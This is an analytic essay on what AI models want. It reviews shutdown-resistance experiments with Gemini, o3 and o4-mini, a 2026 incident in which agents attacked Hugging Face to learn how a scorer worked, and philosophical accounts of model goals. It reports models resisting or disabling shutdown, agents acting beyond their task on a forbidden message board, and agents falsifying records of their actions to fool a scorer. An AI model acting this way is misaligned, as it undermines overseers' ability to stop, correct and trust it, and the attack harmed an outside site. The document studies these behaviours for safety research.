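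The interpretability team behind Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning it could read. The model had to keep requesting maths problems and submit all its answers at the end. After its third request, it learned that the next one would shut it down. The researchers counted it as complying only if it made that next request immediately, so even saving its work first counted as a failure. They ran each version 1,000 times:

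- With no advance warning, the model complied 7% of the time.
- When the prompt warned it that a shutdown might come and told it to comply, it did so 84% of the time.
- When the prompt also made clear that shutdown took precedence over everything else, it complied every time.
- It still complied every time when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it.

The last two prompts also eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini. When the shutdown came after the models had submitted their answers, all three complied every time.

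Gemini's reasoning suggested why it had resisted shutdown. In the version with a warning, whenever it failed to comply, it wrote that it had to finish its task or avoid losing its work. In 89% of those failures, it also wrote that the shutdown notice might be part of the real challenge. One of the researchers compared its situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game might assume that the puzzle is to get around this rule. The reasoning didn't prove this explanation, but the researchers could test it by changing the instructions.

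Google DeepMind also ran Palisade's clearer prompts in its own environment and confirmed that they worked less well than the prompts it had written. It concluded that models are very sensitive to wording and that this environment provides little evidence about self-preservation either way. Palisade's results don't quite support the opposite conclusion. Later in 2025, Palisade Research wrote in *Help keep AI under human control* that current training appears to produce models that "go hard" at tasks, which makes them harder to interrupt. That explanation, like Google DeepMind's, requires a strong tendency to finish tasks but no wish to survive. The two groups disagree more about how much the instructions are to blame. One commenter pointed out that a person told to let go of their pen during a quiz probably wouldn't hide it.

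A commenter on Palisade's post suggested another possible explanation, that the models act as if a hidden grader would score them, as in training. He rewrote the prompt so that shutting down earned the points. In 100 runs each, o3 and o4-mini then never resisted, and codex-mini resisted once. But he had refined the prompt on two of the models, and a prompt that awards points for shutting down is also a very clear instruction, so a model with the goal of obeying the user would comply too.

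The possible aims lead to different predictions if an experimenter changes the right condition:

| Possible aim | Changed condition | Prediction if this is the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the maths problems | Shutdown comes after the answers are in | The model complies |
| Continuing to run | Shutdown comes after the answers are in | The model still resists |
| Following instructions as it understands them | The prompt clearly ranks shutdown above the task | The model complies |
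| Satisfying an imagined grader | The user asks for shutdown, but only answers earn points | The model resists |
| Solving a supposed puzzle | Shutdown comes during ordinary work, with no sign of a test | The model stops looking for a way around it |
| Playing an AI that fears death | The task stays the same, but the prompt describes an ordinary program | The model resists less |

In Google DeepMind's experiments, the models complied with shutdown once they had finished their tasks, which suggests that they didn't strongly aim to keep running, though they could still have a weaker preference for it. When Schlatter and colleagues told models that they would "never run again", all the models resisted shutdown more often. The researchers thought the models had probably recognised this as fiction, so the result could mean either that they were playing a part or that they wanted to survive. Replacing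 "allow yourself to be shut down" with "allow the machine to be shut down" reduced resistance in o3 but not in the other models.

Part of the remaining dispute is about what should count as a self-preservation goal. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that a model avoids shutdown because it recognises that shutdown would stop it from completing its task, and that a stronger instruction overrides this reasoning without removing it. A reply distinguished a model that avoids shutdown to finish its current task from one with a general tendency to preserve itself. The commenter thought this made little difference to the danger, because a model could conclude in every new task that it needs to stay on. The reply seems right about what the experiment shows. Changing the task can remove the first model's reason to resist shutdown, but not the second's.

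*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that most of Schlatter and colleagues' results with twelve of their models might well be evidence against widespread resistance to shutdown. It accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but asks whether this supports the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when doing so would cause an existential catastrophe.

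### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident wanted

The agents that attacked the site Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more reasoning to examine. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how an automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

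OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test in which each had to obtain a secret string, or "flag", by exploiting a particular flaw. Many of the tasks were impossible. The agents found another way to work out their flags, but believed that a scorer would read the records of their actions and fail them for using it. About 1,200 of them shared ideas on a message board they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 joined the attack, hoping to find records of other runs that would show how the scorer worked.

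The most direct evidence for their motive comes from 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The investigators had AI analysis agents read each one's record and label the reasons it had expressed. Ninety-seven expressed an interest in the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, 66 in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. When the analysis agents had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' records for about 30%.

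Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels closely, and they warn that the two leading motives were often hard to tell apart. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack. They often adopted the perspective of the agent whose record they were reading without questioning it. Many attackers also had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined in the hope of finding something interesting to share.

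The circumstances give the conclusion some independent support. Many agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible, so a stolen solution would not have helped them. One important coordinator appeared to lose interest in the attack when it found no connection to the test, although its record ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

The agents also had little apparent reason to disguise their reasoning. They worked hard to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsified results. But they didn't seem interested in altering their written reasoning, and one wrote that its thoughts weren't necessarily logged. They also wrote openly that the attack was outside the scope of their task, and one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it".

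Understanding the scorer was presumably a means to something else, and the reasoning leaves open what that was. Several changes to the test would separate the possibilities:

- *Passing the test.* OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that read the agents' records, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. An agent that wanted only to pass would submit its flag and stop if someone told it this.
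- *Solving the task as set.* An experimenter could offer an agent either a legitimate solution or information about the scorer. An agent with this aim would take the solution.
- *Helping other agents.* If an agent's own result were already final, only an agent that cared about the others' results would have a reason to keep working on the scorer.
- *Carrying out assignments.* The message board could keep all its information but contain no requests. An agent that treated requests as instructions would then have less reason to join.
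- *Gaining access for its own sake.* If the scorer's code were freely available, an agent that wanted access only as a means would no longer need to attack anything.

The agents' behavior suggests that no single aim explains what all of them did. One decided not to run an experiment that would have helped the others because it might have lost its own result. Another, with plenty of time left, agreed to end its run so that the others could learn from it, reasoning that its own chances were already close to zero. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which makes it hard to distinguish helping from following instructions.

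Nobody can now run these tests on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI has deactivated it, even for its own researchers. Researchers could run the same tests on other models, but the results would be weaker evidence about these agents' goals.

### What ChatGPT wants

If the agents' aims differed from one run to the next, it is unclear what it would mean for the model itself to have a goal. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman discuss a question of this kind in *What Does ChatGPT Want? An Interpretationist Guide*. *Interpretationism* is the theory that a system's beliefs and desires are whatever the best interpretation of its behaviour attributes to it. It belongs to the same tradition as Dennett's intentional stance. An interpretationist treats ChatGPT's written reasoning as more behaviour to interpret, along with its answers and actions, and doesn't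 have to find a desire among its activations or take its word for what it wants.

A good interpretation of a system has to fit its behaviour across many situations. Suppose a user asks ChatGPT to play an innkeeper who wants his guests to leave. For twenty messages, ChatGPT complains about their luggage and serves them cold soup. Then the user asks for help with a tax form, and ChatGPT politely helps. The interpretation that ChatGPT wanted the guests to leave fits the first twenty messages but not the last one. The interpretation that it wanted to do what the user asked fits all of them, so the wish for the guests to leave belongs to the innkeeper, the character ChatGPT was playing.

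If ChatGPT instead tried to get the user to abandon the tax form, the innkeeper's goal might have outlasted the role. Ending a role therefore helps test whether a goal belonged to the character or to the model. Schlatter and colleagues similarly suggest that a model facing shutdown might be imitating someone trying to avoid death, like an actor in an improvised scene.

A human actor who plays an innkeeper has his own reasons for doing so, such as earning wages. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, points out that people also have reasons for conversing. They ask questions because they want to know something and think the other person may be able to tell them. He asks whether language models do anything similar. The helpful assistant that fills in the tax form may itself be a character that developers have trained the model to play by default. The same model can also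 play an unhelpful character. It may have no further goal behind all these characters that is comparable to the actor's goal of earning wages.

An interpretationist need not decide in advance whether the model has a goal of its own. Helpfulness is a good candidate if it explains what the model does in nearly every role, including why it takes up and drops the roles. If each character's behaviour makes sense only in terms of that character's aims, it is better to attribute goals to the characters. Some philosophers would want more than a good interpretation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, examines both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act, so what happens inside the model also matters to them.

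When a model disables a shutdown script, the script stops working whether the model was acting as itself or portraying a character. The distinction matters more for deciding what to change. A developer may be able to remove a character's goal by changing the prompt that brings the character out. If the goal persists whatever part the model plays, the developer will probably have to change the training.
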